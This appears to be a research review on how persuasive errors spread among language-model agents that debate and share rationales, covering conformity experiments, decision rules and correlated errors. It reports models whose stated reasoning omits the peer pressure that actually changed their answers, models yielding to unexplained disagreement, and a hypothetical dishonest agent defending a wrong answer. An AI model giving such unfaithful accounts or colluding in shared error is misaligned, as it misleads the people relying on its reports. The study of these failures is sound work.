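# How persuasive errors spread among language-model agents that share their reasoning

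## Why language-model agents exchange written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it pursue a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents, each able to affect what another does or the information it has, for instance by sending it messages or writing to a shared file.

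Most research on how agents influence one another uses a simpler arrangement, in which several copies of one model, each with its own instructions and conversation history, work on the same question. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of this kind and found that about four-fifths of the designs used a single base model for all the agents. Only 6% of the designs let agents look anything up. In commercial practice, however, the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected their agents on purpose, except in coding tools where one agent assigns subtasks to others.

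An agent usually shares its answer with the other agents along with a rationale, the written reasoning for that answer. In 86% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, the other agents receive the rationale word for word. The rationale lets another agent check the answer by redoing the steps, which it couldn't do with the answer alone. But as Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a model's written reasoning need not describe the computation that produced its answer, and a wrong answer can come with a fluent rationale.

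### The debate protocol

Most later work builds on a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024). Each agent first answers the question separately and writes down its reasoning. The software then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt, with a request for a revised answer. The designer can repeat this exchange for any number of rounds. Du and colleagues mainly used three agents and two rounds, with gpt-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old.

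Du and colleagues expected agents that share their reasoning to do better because they would find one another's mistakes. Several attempts by one model at the same problem often end in different answers, and when two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Seeing a faulty derivation next to a sound one gives an agent a chance to notice the faulty step that it wouldn't get working alone. Du and colleagues based the approach on Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", in which intelligence emerges from many simple parts working together.

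Exchanging written reasoning improves answers only if sound rationales persuade mistaken agents more often than flawed rationales persuade agents that were right. The protocol doesn't guarantee this, because good and bad rationales appear in the same form and in the same part of the prompt. Du and colleagues themselves reported debates in which the agents settled on a wrong answer and then confidently affirmed it. Later studies have found that debate often does no better than a simple vote over separate answers.

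### Voting and consensus

When the discussion ends, the software has to turn several answers into one. Voting rules count the answers that the agents back. Consensus rules keep the discussion going until enough agents accept the same answer, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules while holding the rest of the debate fixed:

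| Rule | How it settles the answer |
|---|---|
| Simple voting | Each agent casts one vote |
| Ranked voting | Each agent orders the proposed answers from best to worst |
| Approval voting | Each agent votes for as many answers as it likes |
| Cumulative voting | Each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers |
| Majority consensus | More than 50% of agents agree |
| Supermajority consensus | More than 66% agree |
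| Unanimity consensus | All agree |

In the voting protocols, a tie leads to another round of discussion and another vote. The choice of decision rule can affect accuracy substantially. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, averaged about 28% accuracy on a set of long murder mysteries under the consensus rules and scored above 50% under every voting rule.

Some papers use "consensus" more loosely. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) use it for a rule that takes the last speaker's answer at the final turn, whether or not the others agree. In other designs, a separate judge agent reads the transcript and decides. Majority voting is the most common decision rule. Motger and colleagues found it in 46% of the designs that specified a rule, compared with 21% for consensus.

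### An example in two rounds

In an invented example, a van drives 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed over the whole trip? The drive out takes two hours and the return takes one, so the van covers 120 kilometres in three hours, and its average speed is 40 km/h.

Three agents answer separately. Agent B gives 40, with a one-line rationale that divides 120 by 3. Agent C also gives 40 and writes out both travel times. Agent A gives 45, with a longer rationale that reads well. It argues that the two legs are the same length, so each speed applies to half of the trip, so the two speeds count equally, and the average of 30 and 60 is 45. The third step is wrong because, although each speed applies to half of the distance, the van spends twice as long at the lower one.

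Now each agent reads the other two responses and revises. Agent A stays at 45 and adds that its peers have given the slow leg too much weight. Agent C stays at 40. Agent B writes that its first calculation overlooked the equal length of the legs, and changes its answer to 45.

Adoption means that an agent replaces its own answer with a peer's. Agent B's adoption is harmful because it replaced the correct answer, 40, with the wrong one, 45. If Agent A had moved to 40 instead, its adoption would have been beneficial. A vote before the discussion would have returned 40 by two to one, but a vote afterwards returns 45 by the same margin. In the transcript, Agent B's change looks like a considered correction.

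With the answers at 45, 45 and 40, the result depends heavily on the decision rule. Simple voting and majority consensus both give 45. Supermajority consensus also gives 45, but only just, because two agents out of three make 66.7%. Unanimity consensus sends the group into another round, in which Agent C faces two peers who agree with each other. If Agent C then gives way, the group reaches wrong unanimity, where all agents give the same incorrect answer. The last-speaker rule gives 40 if Agent C speaks last and 45 otherwise.

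### Where an error can enter or gain weight

The 45 in this example began as an agent's own mistake, but it could equally have come from a document. Becker and colleagues list retrieval systems and web search among the sources of false information, along with invented facts and misreading. If Agent A had found the figure on a homework site, it would have been following the protocol honestly, and its peers might have seen only its argument, not the page. Agent A could also be a dishonest participant, instructed to defend 45 whatever the others write. Its message might be identical in all three cases, so Agent B, which sees only the message, could not tell them apart.

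An error can also reach agents that never read the original message. After Agent B switches to the wrong answer, a fourth agent that reads only Agent B's response sees no sign that the answer came from Agent A, so Agent B looks like a separate source. Motger and colleagues note that chains, in which each agent builds on the one before, are prone to passing errors along. About a tenth of the designs in their review send summaries instead of full messages, and a summary can omit the detail that would have exposed the mistake, such as Agent C's two travel times in this example. A few systems keep a memory from one debate to the next, so an error made in one debate can affect answers in a later one.

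Other features of a debate change how much weight agents give a false claim. One is a label describing the source. Batra and colleagues found that a model's preference for a peer's answer shifts more when the peer is described as having a strong or poor track record than when it is described as a professor or an ordinary member of the public. The label may be wrong, and anyone who writes or tampers with the prompt can set it. Some designs also attach confidence scores to messages, and these too can be wrong or tampered with.

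Speaking order also affects how much influence an answer has. In 42% of the designs in the review by Motger and colleagues, the agents speak one after another, so an early answer is already in the prompt when later agents form theirs, and it can anchor them. Designs in which all agents write at the same time avoid this. If the group's final answer is taken from the last speaker, the last position has influence too.

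The rule that combines the agents' answers can also discard a correct one, even if an agent still holds it. In the example, Agent C kept the correct answer, 40, to the end, but a majority vote discarded it.

### Why a changed answer does not show influence

Agent B changed its answer to Agent A's after reading Agent A's argument, but it might have changed its answer anyway. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An instruction to reconsider may also suggest that something was wrong with the first attempt, and a further round gives the model another attempt at the problem. Since 45 is the mistake that most people make on this question, Agent B could well have reached it on its own. In the main experiment of *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o reconsidered multiple-choice questions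 on which they had disagreed, and 37% of the answers changed without the model seeing a peer's answer.

In the self-reflection control, the experimenter asks Agent B to reconsider its first answer, using the same wording as in the debate but leaving out the peers' responses. If Agent B still moves to 45, the debate provides no evidence that Agent A caused the change. If Agent B keeps 40 in the control and moves to 45 only after reading its peers' responses, the change counts as conformity, meaning that the agent adopted a peer's answer when it would otherwise have kept its own.

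Hao and colleagues run the control alongside two other conditions, all starting from the same first answer. In one, the agent sees only its peers' answers, and in the other it also sees their rationales. If Agent B had kept 40 when working alone and when shown only the answers "45" and "40", but changed it when it also saw the rationales, the written reasoning would be the most likely cause of the change.

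The comparison depends on how closely the conditions match. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) keep the structure of the revision prompt and the agent's own earlier answer the same, and vary the peers' responses. They also have the agent read rationales for unrelated problems to test whether a longer, busier prompt is enough to change an answer, though they note that these rationales may still contain useful arithmetic or formatting. Batra and colleagues give the reflecting agents as many rounds as the debating ones, so that the effects of extra computation aren't attributed to debate. Even careful controls leave some doubt about any single case, because an agent that kept its answer once might change it if asked to reconsider again. The method is therefore more reliable for estimating rates over many questions than for explaining what one agent did.

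The exposure-matched baseline addresses a different confusion, which arises when some agents have read false evidence. Suppose one agent in three has read a misleading passage and the group still gets most questions right. The two agents who never saw the passage could have outvoted the third without any discussion, so the group's accuracy doesn't show that discussion corrected the misinformed agent.

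A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one of three agents has read the misleading passage and answers two-choice questions correctly 20% of the time, while the two that haven't read it are each right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. A majority vote is right if both agents without the passage are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if exactly one of them is right and the misinformed agent is too (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.064). The vote is therefore right about 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the misinformed agent alone, even though no agent has persuaded another. If none of the three had read the passage, the vote would be right about 90% of the time.

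A debate with one misinformed agent should therefore be compared with that 70%. If the debate also scores 70%, its apparent robustness comes only from majority voting. If it scores 60%, the discussion has done harm, because the misinformed agent has persuaded peers who would have outvoted it. If it scores 80%, the discussion has repaired part of the damage. Becker and colleagues build the baseline by drawing three separate samples from the same model, giving the false passage to as many of them as have it in the debate, and taking the majority answer. They repeat this for zero, one, two and three exposed agents. Comparing the debate with a group that never saw the passage would instead measure the combined effect of the false passage and the discussion.

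The self-reflection control applies to a single agent's revision and the exposure-matched baseline to the group's result, so one comparison can show an effect when the other does not. Peers may cause many changes that are detectable against the control, while the group scores the same as the baseline because the discussion corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong.

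## How a written rationale changes another agent's answer

Agent B changed its answer from 40 to 45 after reading Agent A's argument about the van. The figure 45, the steps that led to it, or the mere fact that a peer disagreed could have caused the change. Experimenters can separate these effects by changing one part of a message at a time and recording the reader's answer.

### How often peers' answers change a stable one

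Hao and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of the questions, which produced 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent and one contested question. The researchers excluded the 37% of cases in which the agent changed its answer in the self-reflection control, leaving 3,277 stable cases. In 29.3% of the stable cases, an agent shown only the answers of its four peers, without their reasoning, switched to one of those answers.

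Those 960 switches did slightly more good than harm. In 349 the agent moved from a wrong answer to the correct one, in 295 from correct to wrong, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. The benefit could not have been much larger, because nearly half of the stable agents with a wrong answer had no peer with the correct one, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. After adjusting for how many peers shared the agent's own answer, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents were only modestly more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one. Agents with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer adopted the correct answer 33% of the time, while agents with a correct answer adopted a wrong one 24% of the time.

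When the agents could also read their peers' rationales, they changed another 487 answers that had not changed in the control or when they saw only their peers' answers. These changes included 166 harmful adoptions and 146 beneficial ones. On the contested questions, individual accuracy rose from 42% in the self-reflection control to 46% with full rationales. Over all 4,900 questions, however, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, because the rationales corrected the majority on 107 questions and misled it on another 107. The exchange also used 57% more tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill a model's work.

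The baseline depends heavily on the model. In the self-reflection control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on contested questions and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it could see its peers' answers. The baseline also depends on the prompt's wording. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

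### What the argument adds to the answer

Hao and colleagues tested what the argument contributes by fixing a question and a wrong answer and varying how a single peer presented that answer. The peer either just stated it, asserted that it was correct, or supported it with an empty or a specific rationale. The empty rationale praised the answer for fitting the general direction of the question without discussing the subject matter. The specific rationale made a flawed argument about the subject matter. On a question about which features of share-price returns a standard volatility model captures, the specific rationale explained one feature correctly, included a wrong one by loose association, and dismissed a right one.

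| How the peer presents the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages give the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer. Compared with the bare answer, empty text that only looked like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer, made no clear difference to Qwen3-Plus, and made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt it. A rationale specific to the question raised adoption in all three models, by 9 to 25 points over the empty text. When the experimenters repeated the test on GPT-4o with different materials, the empty text raised adoption by only 2 points over the bare answer, and the specific rationale raised it by another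 12.

The rates in the table are a poor guide to ordinary debates. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed prone to harmful adoption. The prompt also gave the correct answer as the model's earlier answer, which was true in only 253 of the cases. In 193 others, GPT-4o's real first answer had been the same mistake the peer was now proposing, which helps to explain why it adopted a bare answer 64% of the time. The peer messages also differed in length. The empty text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer than the empty text. Length alone can't explain the whole pattern, since the longer empty text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the peer's answer, but the design can't separate the effect of a better argument from that of a longer one.

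Batra and colleagues took natural messages from debates and measured something finer than whether the answer flipped. They worked with three small open-weight models, whose internal probabilities an experimenter can read. If the reader's previous answer is X and a disagreeing peer gave Y, the adoption margin is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer at the moment it has to choose. A negative margin means that the model still prefers its own answer, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 2.7. A message can therefore have a measurable effect even if the answer stays the same.

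They then split each peer's message into its answer line and its reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the answer line alone raised the margin by 0.59, and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31. The reasoning's share of the influence was therefore 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. On Gemma-4-E4B, the share was 60%. On Qwen, the share varied little by subject, from 66% on knowledge questions to 72% on questions about safety and refusal. The two effects added up to roughly the effect of the whole message on Qwen, but not on the other two models, so the share is only approximate. It probably also overstates the influence of the argument itself, because the reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports even without the answer line.

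### Which wrong answers a reader accepts

The same message can persuade one reader and fail with another, because each reader already leans towards some answers. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this with a formula. Let q be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers before the message arrives, and p the probabilities afterwards. For a message that proposes Y to a reader who prefers X,

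log [p(Y) / p(X)] = w · log [q(Y) / q(X)] + t.

The left side is the adoption margin. On the right, t is the message's push toward Y, and w is the weight the model keeps on its earlier leaning. A model that updated by the rules of probability would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, so all nine discounted what they had already worked out.

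Suppose that Agent B initially gives 40 a probability of 80%, 45 a probability of 15%, and 50 a probability of 1%, with w = 0.4 and t = 1. After a message in favour of 45, the margin is 0.4 × log(0.15 / 0.80) + 1 = 0.33, so Agent B switches to 45. After an equally forceful message in favour of 50, the margin is 0.4 × log(0.01 / 0.80) + 1 = −0.75, so Agent B stays at 40. If Agent B had given its own calculation full weight (w = 1), the margin for 45 would have been −0.67, and it would have stayed at 40 after the first message too.

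Across twelve models and eight subject areas, Kawada and Kellis found that a candidate answer persuaded a model more when the model had already assigned it a higher probability. A model therefore most readily accepts from others the mistakes it tends to make itself. This is a problem for debates among copies of one model, because the copies tend to make mistakes that the model reading them was already close to making. Applying these results to debates is an extrapolation, though. The experiments mostly concern short candidate answers, such as a calculator's output, and a page of argument may do more than shift the model toward an answer by a fixed amount.

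Models also accept a wrong answer more often when it is harder to refute. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models by having them solve puzzles from lists of clues, then pressing them to accept a wrong solution. With extended reasoning switched off, the models adopted the wrong solution 6.4% of the time if a single clue refuted it, and 48.0% of the time if refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Every model gave way more often on the harder-to-check question even when both questions used the same clues, so the difference doesn't come from some puzzles being harder overall. On well-known facts, the same models almost never gave way over three rounds of pressure. Models that resisted tended to carry out the one-clue check in their reply, quoting the clue that ruled the answer out.

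However, a model that can tell an answer is wrong may still use it. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge candidate solutions to logical constraint problems, and separately let them use the same candidates when answering. Models that had correctly rejected a candidate went on to adopt it 93 to 100% of the time. A correct rejection made the most difference where checking took the least work. In a debate, an agent that can spot a faulty step may likewise not use that ability unless something in the protocol makes it do so, though a common hope for debate is that such an agent will reject the conclusion.

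A model relies less on a rationale for its answer when it also has the source documents. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) gave a DeepSeek model a question, the relevant passages, a proposed answer and a rationale, and varied only the rationale. The model had to return a final answer and a verdict on whether the evidence supported the proposed one. Compared with no rationale, a sound one raised accuracy by half a point on one of the three question sets and lowered it by a point on the other two. Swapping a key name or date in the rationale, or making it argue for another answer, changed the final answer in 2 to 30% of cases and the verdict in 34 to 55%. Harmless paraphrases changed the verdict in at most 4%, so the model was reacting to the content rather than the wording.

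The prompt in that test asked the model to check the rationale. Without that request, corrupted rationales still changed the verdict in 10 to 22% of cases. Many of these changes are reasonable, since a faulty argument deserves rejection even if its conclusion is right. The cases where the verdict didn't change are more worrying. Zhang and Wu showed a human annotator ten corrupted rationales that the model had accepted, without revealing the model's verdict. The annotator rejected or marked as unclear nine of the ten. In most debate designs, the agents have no passages to consult, so the argument can more easily change the answer as well.

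### The name on the message

An agent gives the same text different weight depending on who appears to have written it. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses in the prompt, so that the peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier opinion and the agent's text as the peer's. In other prompts they described the peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the adoption margin towards the affected text.

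| Change in the label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own earlier opinion instead of a peer's | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Strong track record instead of a poor one | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Moving a response elsewhere in the prompt without changing its label shifted the margin by less than 0.04 in every model. The models therefore did give extra weight to text they took for their own. A stated record had more influence than a title in all three models, although Gemma-4-E4B also gave the title considerable weight, and a poor record more than offset the title's effect.

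Group labels have a smaller effect, which may depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that had to answer immediately went along with a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when its members had no group label, and 16.7% when they were labeled as members of the model's own group. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the rates were 6.7% and 8.1%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reasoning first also roughly halved the overall rate of conformity.

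### When the reader's answer changes

Batra and colleagues tested whether an agent's revised answer results from the new reasoning that precedes it in the transcript. They took responses in which the agent had changed its answer after reading its peers, and forced it to choose right after that reading, before it wrote any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice matched the revised answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% for changes in the self-reflection control, where the agent had read no peers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, a narrower gap, and 48.5% and 12.6% on Gemma-4-E4B.

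Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen. Inserting neutral filler before the forced choice left the gap intact, at 47 points. Inserting reasoning the model had written for an unrelated question reduced the gap to under 5 points, mostly because the control figure rose from 22% to 48%. They conclude that the agent's reasoning often elaborates a decision the model has already made.

That conclusion is plausible for many of the changes, but the figures are also consistent with a weaker one. In a debate, the answer that the agent will move to is usually already in the prompt, whereas an agent reconsidering alone has to come up with a new one. For that reason alone, an early forced choice should match the final answer more often in debate. In roughly a third to a half of the debate cases, the two did not match, so the reasoning may have made the difference there. The halving of conformity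 in *LLMs Trust Their Own* also suggests that the reasoning can matter.

To trace the influence inside the models, Batra and colleagues blocked attention, the operation through which a model, at each position in a text, draws on earlier positions. Blocking attention from all later positions to the peers' messages removed the messages' entire effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It removed only 80% of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B, where most layers carry context in a running internal state that the block doesn't reach. Blocking only the position where the model picks its answer removed less than half of the effect in every model, so most of the influence travels through the text between the messages and the answer. An auditor who looked only at attention, or only at the final step, would underestimate the peers' contribution.

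One control in this experiment hid the model's own earlier response from it instead of hiding its peers' messages. The peers' messages then had a 14% larger effect on Qwen and a 20% larger effect on Gemma.

### What remains of the abandoned answer

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asks whether an agent that gives way has dropped the view behind its first answer or only stopped stating it. The experiment uses questions with a hidden middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain, which neither the question nor any agent mentions. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answers again. During this second answer, the experimenters look for the unmentioned middle step in the model's intermediate layers, using a method that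 translates internal activity into the words the model is disposed to produce.

Between 8% and 90% of the agents switched answers, depending on the model. Ni and Zou scored how often the original middle step ranked among the top 100 words or word fragments in layers they had chosen in advance, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. Among agents that switched, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. At least some agents in the first three models were apparently still computing the original middle step while giving a different answer. Almost all the switches came from questions about birthplaces and universities. On capitals, 14 agents switched in Qwen3.6-27B and none in the other three models.

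Hiding the agent's own first answer from it made three of the four models give way more often. When the words "answer submitted" replaced that answer, the rate rose from 8% to 89% of questions for Qwen3.5-4B, from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B, and from 25% to 36% for Gemma-4-E4B. It fell from 90% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B. Together with the authorship effect that Batra and colleagues found, this suggests that many models use their own earlier text as an anchor. Trimming that text to save space may therefore make agents much easier to sway. The middle step was still detectable in all four models with the answer hidden, so the models can work it out again from the question.

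Here too, how often the peers persuaded a model depended on their argument. When they stated a false middle step, claiming that the church is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, they persuaded Gemma-4-E4B 52% of the time, compared with 25% for the bare answer, and Qwen3.6-27B 49% of the time, compared with 39%. They persuaded all four models least often when they conceded the correct country but gave it the wrong capital, though Gemma's rate was only one percentage point below its rate for the bare answer. These messages also differed in length, and Ni and Zou treat the comparison as exploratory.

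The presence or absence of an internal trace of the old premise doesn't prove whether an agent still believes it or was persuaded to drop it. When a coordinator ordered the agents to state a given answer whatever they thought, the middle step was barely detectable in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Ni and Zou also tried to restore agents' original answers by strengthening the original middle step inside the model. This worked in 41% of attempts in Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. In free debates among copies of each model, choosing the answer favoured by the internal readings was no more accurate than taking the most common stated answer after one round of exchange.

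### Challenges without evidence in recent models

Most of these experiments use small or older models. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested twelve settings of newer models, including three GPT-6 models and three Claude 5.5 models. Each model played a senior associate on an audit team and estimated a reserve in a fictional company's accounts. Management's figure for the reserve was lower than the audit team's. The model then received a message saying that someone had reviewed its estimate and thought it too high or too low. The message gave no reason and said that no further information was available, so any change was a response to the disagreement alone. The control was a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. For eight of the settings, the table shows the share of trials in which the estimate changed.

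| Model | Partner: "too low" | Partner: "too high" | Peer: "too low" | Peer: "too high" | Neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 36% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 17% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 11% | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 94% | 81% | 56% | 25% |
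| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 100% | 100% | 97% | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 89% | 80% | 74% | 40% |

Newer models differ in how easily a colleague can change their estimates. GPT-6 Astra hardly moved for anyone, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored a fellow associate but gave way to the partner in charge almost every time. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly moved only towards the more cautious estimate. Evidence had moved these models the other way, though. When the original materials included documents that backed management's explanation, their estimates were 20 to 70 points closer to management's figure, on a scale where 100 is the whole gap between the two sides.

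How much the models changed their estimates also depended on who challenged them. The client's finance chief, who had a stake in a lower reserve, never persuaded a GPT-6 model, Opus or Sonnet to lower its estimate. In most settings, a reviewer from another audit firm, who had no stake in the reserve, moved the estimate at least as much as a fellow associate did. When the partner or the finance chief added a hint about a promotion or a job, the models changed their estimates less and often described the hint as a threat to their independence.

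The audit task has no correct figure, so the experiment measures changes in the models' answers rather than errors. It also covers only one fictional client, each challenger objects only once, and the challengers are people in named roles rather than other agents. Even so, it shows that several recent models will revise a reasoned judgement after learning only that somebody disagrees.

### What a transcript can explain

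Wang found that when models in the audit experiment revised their estimates, their new rationales usually derived the figure from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. Someone reading the final file would usually see an accounting argument and no sign that a colleague's unexplained objection had prompted it. When models kept their estimates, they wrote in most of their rationales that the challenge had brought no new evidence.

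*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a similar omission in a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, where irrelevant features of a prompt steered models' answers but went unmentioned in their explanations. Batra and colleagues' early forced choices extend the problem to debate, where the unmentioned influence may be a peer. When Kawada and Kellis altered a model's answer by intervening inside the network, the model's stated verdict on that answer could also change afterwards to match.

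Agents sometimes give no reasoning to interpret. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that 5.0% of the agents that agreed with one another after a standard debate on one dataset had written no identifiable reasoning steps. A protocol that made every agent name a ground for its claim cut this to 0.3%, but the ground an agent names may not be what persuaded it.

Transcripts are still useful because they show which messages an agent could read, and anyone can test the arguments in them on their merits, such as the claim that the van's two speeds count equally. An agent's account of why it changed its mind is much weaker evidence. Agent B wrote that its first calculation had overlooked the equal length of the legs, but it might have written the same sentence if it had moved to 45 because a peer sounded sure. Figures for how often reasoning and behaviour diverge also need careful interpretation,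 since the measured rate in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* varied about tenfold depending on how the software extracted a conclusion from the text.

### Predicting and suppressing harmful adoption

Hao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which agents would change their answers, using nine features that a system could record before the agents see one another's answers. These include an agent's confidence, the length of its reasoning, how many peers share its answer and the size of the largest group that agrees on a different answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the model scored 0.80 at picking out agents that would adopt a peer's bare answer, but only 0.66 at picking out those that would exchange a correct answer for a wrong one.

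They then added a warning to the prompt that told the agent not to change its answer merely because others disagreed, and to change it only if it could name a concrete fault in its own answer and say why the alternative was better. For the first trial, they used the answer key to select agents that had been right, had kept their answer in the control, and ranked among the most likely to switch answers. In that group, the warning cut harmful adoption from 53% to 39% and raised accuracy from 43% to 57%.

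A system in use can't check answers against a key, so it has to predict which cases need the warning. When Hao and colleagues gave the warning to the 20% of cases with the highest predicted risk of adoption, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial adoption by 2.1, and moves between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy didn't measurably change. A separate analysis of the agents that started out right suggests why the predictions helped so little. Nearly all the predictive power came from how many peers were on each side, and an agent that disagrees with four others may be the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong.

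## How separate judgments turn into one shared error

Agreement is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the agents could have gone wrong independently. An agent that disagrees with four peers has good reason to reconsider if the four reached their answer separately, but if three of them copied the fourth, it is facing only one opinion. Anyone who reads the result of a vote has the same problem.

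### What independent errors are worth

Suppose three agents each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of the questions (0.7³) and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If their errors always coincide, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 70% of the time and the second and third agents add computation without improving accuracy.

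The difference is larger for unanimous answers. With independent errors, the three agents agree on the right answer 34.3% of the time and on the wrong one 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. With identical errors, the agents always agree, and their answer is right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees three matching answers can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

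Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Score each agent 1 on a question if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between two agents' scores on the same question. It is 0 if one agent's being right makes the other no more likely to be right, and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The effective number of voters among n agents is then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

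The average score of n correlated agents varies by chance as much as that of n_eff independent agents. If the three agents share a single answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, ρ is 0.5, the group is equivalent to 1.5 independent agents, and a majority is right 74.2% of the time. Adding agents helps less than it seems to because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, a thousand agents are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

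A low effective number does not necessarily indicate harm. Any discussion that ends in full agreement lowers the number to 1, even if it corrected many mistakes. Copies of one model also give correlated answers before they communicate, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Interpreting the number therefore requires knowing the group's accuracy, its rate of wrong unanimity, and the same figures for agents that never communicated.

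### Three copies of one model

Batra and colleagues measured all of these in their three small open-weight models. Three copies of a model either debated for three rounds or, in the self-reflection control, reconsidered alone.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority: debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus self-reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
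| Effective voters after self-reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective voters after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The gain for Llama is too small to distinguish from chance. It also averages over opposite changes, including a four-point rise in accuracy on safety questions and a four-point fall on knowledge questions. The rise in shared wrong answers is clearer. All three Llama agents gave the same wrong answer on 11.8% of the questions after self-reflection and on 19.2% after debate.

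The accuracy and unanimity figures cover only questions on which the software could read every agent's first and last answers. Without that restriction, debate appears to improve accuracy by about three points over the first vote, because unreadable answers count as wrong and are most common in the first round. Some of the larger gains that other experimenters report may have a similar cause.

Debate mostly strengthened whichever answer already had the most support. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When that majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, after self-reflection. In the van example, two agents that started with the answer 45 would probably have persuaded the third.

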